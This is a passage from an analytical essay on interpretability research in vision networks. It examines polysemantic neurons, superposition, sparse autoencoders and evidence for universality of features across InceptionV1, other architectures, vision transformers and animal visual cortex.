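Neuron 4e:55 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues described it in the same essay that made the three claims, and admitted that their other examples might have given "an overly rosy picture". They called neurons like this polysemantic, as opposed to pure. A polysemantic neuron responds to different things, such as cats' legs and the fronts of cars, whereas the dog-head neurons respond to different views of the same thing, such as its left and right profiles.

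Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron detects something common to cat faces, car fronts and furry legs. One such explanation is that it detects pairs of shiny circles, since a cat's face and a car's front both have two shiny round shapes side by side. But the neuron's feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the neuron detected paired circles, adding whiskers to the image would not have increased its activation, and legs contain no circles.

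This rules out the obvious candidates for a shared property, but not all of them. The high-low frequency detectors also puzzled the group until someone thought of the right description. But a shared property that nobody can state would not help Claim 1, which is about properties people can put into words. It would also help to check the weights into 4e:55, because a shared property is much less likely if cat faces and car fronts excite the neuron through separate groups of earlier neurons. The essay doesn't show those weights, though it does trace the weights of a car detector.

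### How cars end up in dog neurons

One neuron in mixed4c detects cars. Car-window detectors excite it from the top of the area it covers, and wheel detectors from the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than keeping a neuron just for cars.

Mixed4c has a pure car neuron and had already separated cars from dogs, so the later neurons that respond to both can't have formed because the two were hard to separate. Olah and colleagues used the term superposition for this spreading of a feature across neurons that mainly detect other things. They believed that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

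An invented example shows how two neurons can represent three features. Suppose later layers need to know whether a patch of the image contains a beagle, a poodle or a car. A beagle activates neuron 1, a poodle activates neuron 2, and a car activates both. If the activations are n₁ and n₂, three later neurons can recover the features with

beagle = max(0, n₁ − n₂), poodle = max(0, n₂ − n₁), car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1).

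| In the patch | n₁ | n₂ | Beagle | Poodle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beagle and poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beagle and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

This encoding works perfectly when only a beagle, a poodle or a car is present. But a beagle and a poodle together produce the same activations as a car, and a beagle beside a car doubles the car signal. Superposition is therefore useful for features that rarely occur together, the condition Olah and colleagues gave for cars and dogs.

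Interference is much milder in a large layer. In the example, the direction for cars is only 45° from the direction for each dog. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In mixed4d, which has 528 neurons, the angle between two random directions typically has a cosine of about 1/√528, or 0.04. A car would then add about 4% of its strength to the signal for a typical dog feature.

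The weights show that the car feature goes into dog neurons, but the essay doesn't report a test of whether later layers can separate the two again. Researchers could test this by putting a car and a dog in the same patch of an image, where the account predicts mistakes, or by looking for later neurons that subtract one dog neuron from another, as in the example. Olah and colleagues wrote that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", but the circuit shows only that the network could have avoided mixing cars with dogs. Training may mix features because doing so doesn't hurt performance.

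### What remains of Claim 1

Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to understand. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are effectively 5 × 5 = 25 connections between them. The network has a single weight for all 25, so nobody can examine them separately. A positive weight might be useful for one pair of meanings and have harmless side effects for the other 24. Adding a third such neuron gives 125 combinations.

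Whether polysemantic neurons refute Claim 1 depends on how the claim is worded. 4e:55 is enough to refute the version that says every neuron is a meaningful feature, but not the version that says features correspond to directions, because a direction can combine many neurons. In the invented layer, beagles, poodles and cars each have their own direction even though neither neuron has a single meaning. Olah and colleagues allowed for this when they stated the claim, noting that combinations of neurons are sometimes more useful to study than single neurons.

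Superposition also complicates the claim that features correspond to directions, because recovering a feature can take a threshold as well as a weighted sum. The sum n₁ + n₂ is 2 for a car but 1 for either dog, so the later neuron needs its bias and ReLU to reduce the 1 to 0.

Moving from neurons to directions also makes the claim harder to refute. Anyone can pick 50 neurons from mixed4e, examine them and count the failures. Directions don't come in a ready-made list, so researchers need a method to find them. If the method returns directions that nobody can interpret, a defender of the claim can always reply that the method failed and the real features are elsewhere. In 2020, Olah and colleagues could only hope that researchers would learn to "unfold" a network into pure features, or train networks that have no polysemantic neurons.

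### From good examples to the typical case

The thread's best examples can't show what is typical, because the group chose some of them, such as its curve and hue circuits, for their clarity.

The group's catalog of the first five layers is better evidence because it covers all 1,056 neurons, including the confusing ones. But it doesn't give a success rate. It sorts neurons into families, and the group says many of these are categories of convenience or ones it has little confidence in. The group wrote whole articles about some neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others, so a neuron's place in the catalog is often a first guess. Some neurons in mixed3b seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things.

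The catalog also covers only the easiest part of the network. The group started there because the early layers are close to the pixels and have relatively few neurons. Success in these layers is only weak evidence about mixed4e, the later layer that contains 4e:55.

Olah and colleagues based their belief that understandable neurons are typical across the whole network on "thousands of hours" of study. That experience is some evidence, but people may remember the neurons they figured out better than the ones they gave up on. The belief also covers directions other than single neurons "in some cases", so a polysemantic neuron doesn't clearly count against it.

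A random sample would take much less work. If independent raters examined 100 neurons drawn at random from the whole network and judged 80 of them to be pure, the true share would probably be between about 71% and 87%. Borowski and colleagues tested people's predictions on randomly chosen neurons, but people could do well on that test even when a neuron is polysemantic. Someone who has seen that a neuron fires for cat faces and car fronts can correctly choose a new photograph of a car without having one description that covers both.

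### Sparse autoencoders on the early layers

By 2024, researchers had a general method for finding directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ.

Here b is a constant, d₁ to dₘ are directions that the autoencoder learns, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly direction i is present. Each fᵢ is a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU. There are usually several times more directions than neurons. In a common version, training minimizes

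(reconstruction error)² + λ · (f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x)),

which favors accurate descriptions that use few directions. A larger λ favors fewer directions at the expense of accuracy.

In the invented layer, a car's activations are (1, 1). Describing them as a beagle plus a poodle adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum of the f values. A single direction of length 1 along the diagonal describes them with f = √2, or about 1.4. The penalty on this sum is therefore smaller with the single direction, so an autoencoder with room for three directions should learn one for cars, even without any labels for cars.

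Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The autoencoders had twice as many directions as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph and trained on 5 billion activations in total. The sampling favored positions with large activations because most positions, such as those in backgrounds, produce small ones. To save computation, Gorton trained the mixed3b autoencoder on only the 5×5 branch, whose 96 neurons gave it 768 directions.

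Gorton interpreted the directions with feature visualizations and with photographs from ten levels of activation, which avoids relying only on the strongest examples. One direction in conv2d1 detects brightness gradients. The group had been unable to categorize neuron 44, which contributes most to this direction. The autoencoder split the neuron into brightness gradients at several orientations, color contrasts and complex Gabors.

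In mixed3b, some directions closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to drawn curves at orientations that those ten neurons don't cover. The paper plots some of these new detectors but doesn't give a total.

Neuron 3b:359, which the group had labeled a double curve detector, split mainly into three directions. Two each respond to curves at a single orientation, and the third responds to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error, and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double detector fell and those of the two single detectors rose. This fits the idea that 3b:359 holds two features in superposition, but the decomposition depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

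The autoencoder found matching directions without using the group's list of neurons, which confirms that mixed3b represents curves much as the group had said. The results also show that the family extends beyond the ten neurons assumed to make it up, and that some neurons the group couldn't describe contribute to features that people can describe.

It is unclear how common this is, because Gorton offers the results as examples and doesn't try to establish a general trend. The paper also doesn't report how well InceptionV1 classifies photographs when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the original activations, which would bear much more directly on whether the directions are "fundamental".

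Gorton later found that training on one branch at a time had missed some features. Many features from an autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b were spread across branches, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the results for curves still hold.

For the later layers, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* used autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest directions for each input. In mixed4a to mixed4e, it found features for colors, animals' body parts, animals on one side of the picture and particular kinds of dog. The study gives examples rather than a full list. It trained the autoencoders only on the ten positions with the largest activations in each photograph, so it may have missed features of plain backgrounds. Neuron 4e:55 would be a good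 test case for the method. If the superposition account is right, the neuron's three meanings should separate into three directions.

### Whether the directions belong to the network

An autoencoder always returns directions, so researchers have to ask whether the network uses those directions or whether they are artifacts of the method. The new curve detectors raise this question because orientation varies continuously, and Fel and colleagues found that mixed3b represents it as a loop. Gorton mentions evidence that curve features lie on a manifold, a continuous shape such as a loop or a curved surface.

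Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle. Autoencoders with more directions divided the circle into shorter arcs, and adding directions could keep helping until there were dozens. If curves lie on a loop, an autoencoder could place directions in the gaps between the ten neurons even if the network has no separate features there. The new detectors would show that mixed3b carries information about curves at those orientations, but their number might depend on the size of the autoencoder.

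The same researchers trained an autoencoder with 7,680 directions on all of mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of the directions pointed almost the same way as their nearest neighbor. These directions could be finely dividing a loop, as before, or they could be duplicates, which this kind of training does little to prevent. Other evidence suggests the problem is limited. When the artificial points varied in distance from the center, as they would if a feature varied in strength, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more directions after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues left open how much manifolds distort autoencoders in practice.

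Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, go further and suggest that geometric objects should be basic units of interpretability alongside directions. Their evidence from a real network comes from a language model, where ages, temperatures, days and colors lie on curved shapes. Sparse autoencoders tended to break such shapes into fragments. If this is also true of vision models, Claim 1 needs more than a better method for finding directions, because it defines a feature as a single number and describing a loop in the activations takes at least two.

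Autoencoders can also differ between identical training runs. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports this in large vision models, where the runs can produce different sets of directions, and tries to prevent it by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the study's comparison can't show that this works, because the runs with the requirement all started from the same directions. Bhalla and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the differences, that two autoencoders can divide the same manifold in different but equally valid ways.

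Artificial data offers a stricter test because researchers know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder. In the simplest setting, the type that keeps a fixed number of directions per input recovered 99.9% of the features. Another type recovered only 3 of 3,200, even though it reconstructed the data well. In a harder setting, the best type recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the directions are right, and rare features are especially easy to miss.

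Even a recovered feature that points in the right direction may have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that 9% of recovered features were causally inert in an excellent autoencoder, and up to 77% in a poor one. Some of the inert features matched the true direction almost perfectly.

Researchers therefore also need to change a feature and see what happens. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) designed a method for doing this in vision models. Each feature comes with photographs that suggest its meaning and a direction that researchers can manipulate to test its influence. In InceptionV1, researchers could suppress one of the new curve directions in mixed3b and check whether later circle detectors respond less to that part of a circle.

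In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) address how hard it is to refute the claim about directions. They assume that a network builds every set of activations from at most K directions in a fixed list. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least 2K directions at once. This gives "fundamental" a precise meaning, but only if the assumption is true.

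The theory also makes testable predictions. Larger autoencoders should keep many of the directions that smaller ones find, and autoencoders trained on different data should share the directions common to both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that represent text. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 directions had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method, mostly found no shared directions.

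The same test would work for mixed3b. If the new curve directions kept their orientations in autoencoders of every size, that would suggest they belong to the network. If larger autoencoders replaced them with more closely spaced directions, the curves would be better described as a continuous loop.

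## Universality: the same features and circuits in other networks and in brains

If other networks contain the same features and circuits as InceptionV1, then some of what the group learned in its months of studying ten curve detectors also applies to those networks. Olah and colleagues held that showing this would require finding matching features, not merely correlated ones, in many models, with the same weights between them across several layers. In March 2020 they called their evidence "anecdotal" and said they had not done enough work comparing networks to give confident answers.

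### Why correlation is not enough

The easiest way to match neurons across two networks is to show both networks the same photographs and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Earlier researchers had found such pairs, but a high correlation doesn't show that two neurons detect the same thing.

An invented set of 1,000 photographs shows how high the correlation could be in Olah and colleagues' example of a fur detector and a dog-body detector:

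| Photographs | Number | Fur detector | Dog-body detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100 | Fires | Fires |
| Other furry things | 20 | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Everything else | 880 | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

The detectors disagree on only 20 photographs, and the correlation between them is about 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Photographs of a sheepskin rug and a bronze dog would show how they differ, but a random sample might contain neither.

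Wrongly matching a dog-body detector in one network with a fur detector in another would also lead to errors in comparing their circuits. A dog-body detector needs input from leg and head detectors, but a fur detector doesn't. Someone who had matched the two would find different incoming weights and might wrongly conclude that the networks build the same feature in different ways.

Correlation can also miss a real match. Suppose two networks each have ten curve detectors spaced 36° apart, but the second set is rotated 18° from the first. No neuron in one network then has an exact partner in the other, although the two families do the same job. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that the preferred orientations vary slightly from network to network. Comparing the tuning curves of whole families is therefore better than looking for matching pairs of neurons.

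A feature may also be spread over several neurons, as Gorton (2024) found in InceptionV1. A search for matching neurons would miss such a feature.

### What the group found in other networks

Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported seeing a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in ordinary convolutional networks they trained from scratch on ImageNet, and in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labeled by type of place. They said they had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, but didn't say how many that was.

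They drew a cautious conclusion. The results led them to suspect that universality was likely true, but they wrote that it would take further work to learn whether these low-level features were the exception or the rule. By January 2021, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* went further and concluded that its own features "seem to be the rule". It located them in four networks:

| Network | Layer | Depth in the network |
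|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

All of these are individual neurons. This matters because a researcher could probably combine hundreds of neurons into a direction that resembles almost anything. Each network also has a family of these neurons that together cover the full circle of orientations.

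The detectors appear roughly a third of the way through each network, which is suggestive, but the percentages are less precise than they look. Each is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, and both networks have few layers. InceptionV1 has three ordinary convolutional layers and nine mixed ones, so mixed3a is the fourth of twelve, at 33%, and the layers on either side of it are at 25% and 42%. AlexNet's 29% fits the second layer of seven, which would put its neighbors at 14% and 43%, so no other AlexNet layer could have come closer to InceptionV1's figure.

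The evidence from networks trained on different data is weaker. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the group found what it described as approximate, "candidate" detectors for three directions of contrast, but it didn't show that these detectors form a complete family.

### One circuit in three networks

Similar feature visualizations are evidence that two networks share a feature, but they don't show how each network builds it. One network could detect curves by joining short arcs and another by comparing the angles at a line's two ends, and their visualizations might still look alike. To compare the circuits, researchers have to identify the features in an earlier layer of each network and examine the weights between the layers.

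The group published such a comparison only for high-low frequency detectors. It applied the factorization it had used on these detectors in InceptionV1 to the weights of AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, one factor looked like a generic fine texture and the other like a generic smooth one. As in InceptionV1, the two factors had nearly opposite spatial weights.

This is the only detailed published evidence from the thread that a circuit recurs, because no other case covers the later feature, the earlier features and the arrangement of weights between them. Hamblin and colleagues' pruning experiment on an AlexNet circle detector is consistent with how InceptionV1 builds circle detectors, but they did not compare the two networks' weights.

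The match could have failed, because the alternative design, which lines up earlier neurons that already compare two textures, would have produced different weights.

AlexNet's detectors, however, more or less had to use the simpler design. They are in the second layer, and the neurons of the first layer respond mostly to simple stripes and colors, so few if any already compare two textures. The results from InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 are better evidence about universality, because their detectors take input from layers further from the pixels, where neurons that compare textures are more likely to exist.

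The comparison also covers only a single step from one layer to the next, which falls short of the standard Olah and colleagues had set of matching features over several layers. The group identified the factors in the other three networks from feature visualizations alone, whereas in InceptionV1 it had also measured how the factors respond to drawn patterns of different frequencies. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows the family of detectors for InceptionV4 but the factors for InceptionV3, so AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 are the only networks besides InceptionV1 for which it shows both.

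Olah made a much stronger claim about universality in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the same circuits form even when the design and the data differ, called this the most remarkable part, and said that a network is "literally learning the same weights". By then, the group had published a comparison of only one step of one circuit in four networks, where the weights were arranged similarly. Olah may have been drawing on unpublished comparisons, but readers can't check those.

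### The comparison that never appeared

The group had planned to publish more. It split what began as a single paper on curve detectors into three, covering how the neurons behave, how the network builds them, and how models compare. The first came out in 2020 and the second, *Curve Circuits*, in January 2021. The third would have been the natural place to report how many networks have curve detectors, how closely they match, and which networks lack them.

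It doesn't seem to have been published. None of the nine articles in the thread compares curve detectors across models. The authorship notes in *Curve Circuits* already divide the curve work into two parts, behavior and construction, and don't mention a third.

No one has given a reason for the gap. Distill (2021) announced on July 2 that it was going on hiatus because its volunteer editors were burned out, and Olah and Cammarata helped draft the announcement with two others. But the journal said that published threads could still add articles, so the hiatus alone doesn't explain the gap. Olah had left OpenAI in December 2020, along with some colleagues, to help start the AI company Anthropic. Either event could have ended the project, or the comparison may have taken more work than anyone had time for.

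The claim that every carefully examined model has curve detectors rests on the group's word. It is probably true of the models they looked at, since anyone can look up feature visualizations for the well-known ones. But there is no list of those models, no measure of how close a match had to be, and no tuning curves from other convolutional networks to compare with the detailed ones from InceptionV1.

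### How much follows from the matches

Across the two articles, the group named six convolutional designs: AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 and three versions of Inception. These designs are not fully independent, because InceptionV3 and InceptionV4 are successors of InceptionV1, and researchers developed all six to do well on the same benchmark. Each network also applies the same small detectors at every position in an image, which favors features that fit in a small window.

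The training data are similar too. ImageNet and Places365 have different labels, but both consist of photographs, and photographers tend to focus on the subject and let the background blur. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concedes that its detectors would not form on some synthetic datasets one could invent. One could also train a network on photographs in which everything is in focus. If the detectors did not form, they would be specific to networks trained on photographs with blurred backgrounds rather than common to vision networks in general.

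The group also knew what it was looking for and judged the matches by eye. In a large layer, such a search can turn up lookalikes by chance. If each of 200 neurons independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of resembling a high-low frequency detector at a given angle, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

A complete family is much less likely to appear by chance. If it required lookalikes at eight angles, and these were independent, the chance would be 0.18⁸, or about one in a million. The real chance is higher because training tends to produce rotated copies of whatever a network learns, so a network with one accidental lookalike would probably have others at different angles. Families are still better evidence than single neurons, but by less than they would be if the lookalikes were independent.

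One good reason to trust the match in AlexNet is that Entezari and Bair had independently described nearly the same neurons there. Nobody seems to have published a similar independent description for VGG19 or the residual network.

It would also help to know how often the search failed. The group displayed curve detectors from four networks. Even if those were a random sample of image classifiers, finding curve detectors in all four would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as few as 47% of image classifiers having them. The sample wasn't random, because these are famous networks that many people had already visualized.

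The small number of features is a bigger problem than the small number of networks. Claim 3 is about features and circuits in general, but the group compared only two families of features, which contain 25 of the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, or about 2%. Both families are simple and close to the input, where networks have the fewest sensible options. Nobody in the thread reported looking for the dog-head circuit in another network, although AlexNet and VGG19 were trained on the same breeds of dog.

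Networks trained on different tasks may differ more in their later layers than in their early ones. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to pair images with their captions instead of sorting them into categories. In the 2021 interview, Olah said that its early layers contain many of the features he had seen in other vision models, but its last layers were very different. They contain a neuron unlike anything he had seen in the networks he studied before, which fires for the color yellow, for the written word "yellow", and for the words "lemon" and "banana".

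This is some evidence that low-level features recur across tasks but that abstract ones may not. A network that only has to name objects gains little from being able to read, so the difference isn't surprising. But it counts against the strongest version of universality, in which a single table of features would cover every layer of every vision model.

### Curve detectors in a vision transformer

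The most useful addition to these comparisons is a non-convolutional network such as a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. Every layer updates these lists, and a mechanism called attention passes information between patches, including distant ones.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on three vision transformers: an ordinary classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The researchers examined 200 of the resulting features in each layer, about 6,600 in total. They concluded that transformers share several features with convolutional networks, such as edges, curves and low-frequency textures.

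They tested the curve features by repeating one of the group's experiments, measuring how strongly each curve feature in the classifier's second layer responds to curves at different angles. Each feature responded to curves at its own angle, and together the features covered the full range of angles. This is a better kind of evidence than most of the group's comparisons between convolutional networks, because it relies on measured responses to a controlled stimulus.

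The match is also looser because the transformer's curve features are directions found by an autoencoder, not neurons. In the study's blind ratings, people found raw neurons much harder to interpret than these features in every layer. So the result is evidence that networks share directions, but little evidence that they share neurons. The curves may also differ in size. The researchers found that early features mostly respond to patterns within a patch, so the transformer's second-layer curves could be much smaller than those in mixed3b, which have a radius of around 60 pixels.

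The same researchers also traced how the transformer builds a feature in its fourth layer that responds to the upper half of a curve. Features for color contrasts in the first layer combine into a line detector in the second, which helps to form a curve detector in the third. Line and curve features then combine into the fourth-layer feature. The researchers called this "mechanistically similar" to the circuit in InceptionV1, which also goes from contrasts to lines, then to simple curve detectors, and then to better curve detectors.

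The order of the steps matches, but the transformer method can't show the most distinctive part of InceptionV1's circuit, which is the position of each piece along the curve. The method averages each feature's activity over all the patches to keep its diagrams small, and this discards the positions. A network that responded to any jumble of lines and small arcs could therefore produce the same diagram as one that responded only when they lay along a curve.

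The connections in the diagram are estimates of how much one feature's activity affects another's on a given image, including the effect of attention, rather than weights. Combining lines into curves is the obvious way to build a curve detector, so two networks could easily arrive at it separately and differ in all the details. The circuit is encouraging because the architectures are so different, but it is one example for one feature, and it matches InceptionV1 only in outline.

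The transformer also has features with no counterpart in the group's work. Some respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image, whatever it contains. Another responds to L-shaped corners that line up with the grid of patches, but not to the same corners when they fall across two or more patches. A convolutional network applies each detector at every position, so its response to a corner should depend much less on where the corner falls.

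The researchers don't name high-low frequency detectors among the shared features. These detectors may still exist in transformers, since the researchers weren't looking for them. This would be fairly easy to check by testing the autoencoder features on the same drawings of fine texture beside coarse texture that the group used for InceptionV1.

Fel and colleagues found that mixed3b represents curves as a continuous loop, which suggests another way to compare networks. If each curve detector covers only part of the loop, two networks could divide it among their detectors differently and still represent curves in the same way. Researchers would then do better to compare the loops than to count detectors or match them one by one.

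### A quirk that networks seem to share

Combing is the preference of InceptionV1's curve detectors for short perpendicular lines. The group reported that it seems to occur in curve detectors from many models, including ones trained on Places365. Line detectors and detectors of other shapes built from lines have it too.

Combing might be better evidence for universality than curve detection itself. Detecting curves is useful, so two networks could both learn to do it by different means. Combing is a preference with no obvious purpose, so finding it in both networks would be harder to explain unless they were built in a similar way.

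Some invented probabilities illustrate the difference. Suppose two networks would both detect curves 95% of the time if they had the same curve circuit, and 80% of the time if their circuits differed. Finding curve detectors in both then favors the same circuit by a ratio of only 95 to 80, or about 1.2. If the corresponding probabilities for combing were 90% and 15%, finding it in both would favor the same circuit by a ratio of 6.

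The real ratio depends on why combing happens, which nobody has established. If combing is a by-product of a convenient way to suppress repeated lines, as the group thought possible, then finding it in different networks points to a shared circuit. But if networks learn combing because it is useful for detecting the spokes of wheels and the marks around clock rims, any network trained on enough wheels and clocks might learn it, and its presence would be evidence more about the photographs than about the circuits. The models trained on Places365 don't settle this, since photographs of places also contain wheels and clocks.

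A less interesting explanation is that the method produces the quirk. Combing is easiest to see in feature visualizations, which the group made in much the same way for every network. If the optimization tends to add small perpendicular lines, they will appear in every network's images. This can't fully explain combing in InceptionV1, where some of the neurons that feed the curve detectors respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. The group published no comparable analysis of the weights for the other networks.

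Researchers could check this by measuring how several networks respond to arcs drawn with and without short perpendicular lines. If the lines raised the response in every network, researchers could then look for a common cause in the weights. If the by-product explanation is right, other networks with combing should have the same indirect route as InceptionV1, through edge detectors that perpendicular lines suppress.

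Combing may also occur in macaque monkeys. Another team applied a process similar to feature visualization to a neuron in a macaque's V4, a region of the visual cortex. One of the images that excited the neuron most was a circular shape with lines sticking outward. The group called this weak evidence, which is fair because it comes from one neuron and an image made by a related method.

### Curves in the monkey brain

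Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality is broadly true of artificial networks, biological ones might learn similar features. Curve detectors were the obvious example, because neuroscientists had already found neurons in macaque V4 that respond to curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* cites work by Pasupathy and Connor (2001) on V4 neurons tuned to the shape of an object's boundary, and by Jiang, Li and Tang (2019) on clusters of V4 neurons that respond to orientation, curvature and corners.

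The resemblance is evidence that different kinds of systems come to detect curves, since a macaque's brain has no convolutional weights and did not learn from labeled photographs. The group also modeled its experiments with drawn curves on earlier experiments with curve-detecting neurons in animals, so the results are fairly easy to compare.

But Pasupathy and Connor had published their findings long before the group studied InceptionV1, so the match was not a prediction that could have failed. Knowing that brains detect curves may also have made researchers more likely to notice curve detectors in a network. The match is also only between features, since nobody has shown that the weights into a V4 neuron follow the pattern of tangent curves found in mixed3b.

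For this reason, Olah and colleagues proposed a harder test in 2020. If researchers could use artificial networks to predict a previously unknown feature, and biologists then found it, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. They mentioned that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

### Frequency contrasts in the mouse brain

Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) came close to passing this test. The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording thousands of neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. They then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. They experimented on this network in place of the neurons because they could run far more experiments on it than on a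 mouse.

For each neuron, they generated the image that most excited the model neuron. They then generated 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible but still produced at least 85% of that response. This resembles feature visualization with a term for variety. The next day, they showed such images to the same mice. The real neurons responded to the varied images at about 75% of the level of their best image, close to the prediction.

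For many neurons, the varied images all had the same pattern in one part of the neuron's window and different pieces of a single texture in the other. The researchers called this bipartite invariance. To confirm it, they built new images from a fixed pattern and random crops of a texture. These excited the real neurons 86% as much as the original varied images did, while images made entirely of texture excited them 31% as much.

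A further analysis of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons provides the link to high-low frequency detectors. In about 77% of them, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. The researchers also took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different stripes. Almost all the model neurons preferred images with a boundary to those with a single set of stripes. In the best image, only frequency changed at the boundary for 39% of the neurons, only orientation for 22%, and both for 38%.

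The researchers write that this property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and that it "may be" something that biological and artificial systems share for detecting boundaries. Their wording is suitably careful, because the evidence for the different parts of the finding varies in strength:

| Finding | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Varied images with a fixed part and a texture part excite the neuron | Living mice |
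| The neuron responds less if either part is removed or replaced | Living mice |
| The texture part prefers higher frequencies | Images generated with the model, and the model's responses to photographs |
| The neuron prefers boundaries where the frequency changes | The model only |

The two-part structure has good support from real neurons, but the evidence for the contrast in frequency, which is the part that matters here, depends mostly on the model. The model is itself a convolutional network, so if such networks have a built-in tendency to respond to changes in frequency, some of the resemblance could come from the model rather than the mouse. To check this, the researchers put simulated neurons of two classic types through the same procedure. These mostly preferred a single set of stripes, so the procedure doesn't find frequency boundaries in everything.

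Frequency also explains little of the model neurons' responses to photographs. The typical neuron's response had a correlation of 0.09 with the frequency in the texture part and −0.14 with the frequency in the fixed part. Both have the expected sign, but each accounts for no more than about 2% of the variation. The group never published the same figures for InceptionV1's detectors, so it is hard to say whether the model neurons differ from them in this respect.

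A clearer difference is how specific a pattern the neurons require. In InceptionV1, the low-frequency side of a detector accepts smooth texture in general, and the factor behind it responds similarly whatever the texture's orientation. The fixed part of a mouse neuron's window requires a specific pattern. When the researchers replaced that pattern with random pieces of photographs, the real neurons' responses fell to 55%. Such pieces often contain fine detail, which would also reduce the response of a high-low frequency detector. But shifting the pattern in the fixed part also lowers the mouse neurons' response, and that should have little effect on a detector of smooth texture in general.

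The study gives no evidence of a shared circuit. The researchers used a detailed map of the connections in one mouse's visual cortex and found that neurons tend to receive input from neurons that tolerate less variation than they do. This fits the general idea that brains build tolerant detectors from stricter ones, but it doesn't show fine-texture neurons exciting a cell from one side of its window and smooth-texture neurons exciting it from the other.

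How well the result meets the test from 2020 also depends on what counts as a prediction. Olah and colleagues named the candidate in print years before the mouse study, but the mouse researchers did not set out to confirm it, and their method for generating images assumed nothing about frequency. At least part of the mouse team probably knew of the idea, because Olah and colleagues had thanked one of its members, Sophia Sanborn, for discussing links between their work and neuroscience.

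However, the test required a previously unknown feature, and physiologists had already found neurons for texture boundaries in cats in the 1990s. The mouse result seems new only in combining a movable fine texture with a fixed, coarser pattern, which no one had predicted from InceptionV1. It supports universality more than the curve cells in V4 do, because it came after the suggestion, but it isn't the surprise that Olah and colleagues had said would be convincing.

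The most direct test would be to show living mice the drawings that the group used on InceptionV1, with fine stripes on one side and coarse stripes on the other. If the mice's neurons fired for the contrast at one orientation, stopped firing when the sides were swapped, and responded similarly across different fine and coarse patterns, this would show a much closer match to high-low frequency detectors than the current evidence can.
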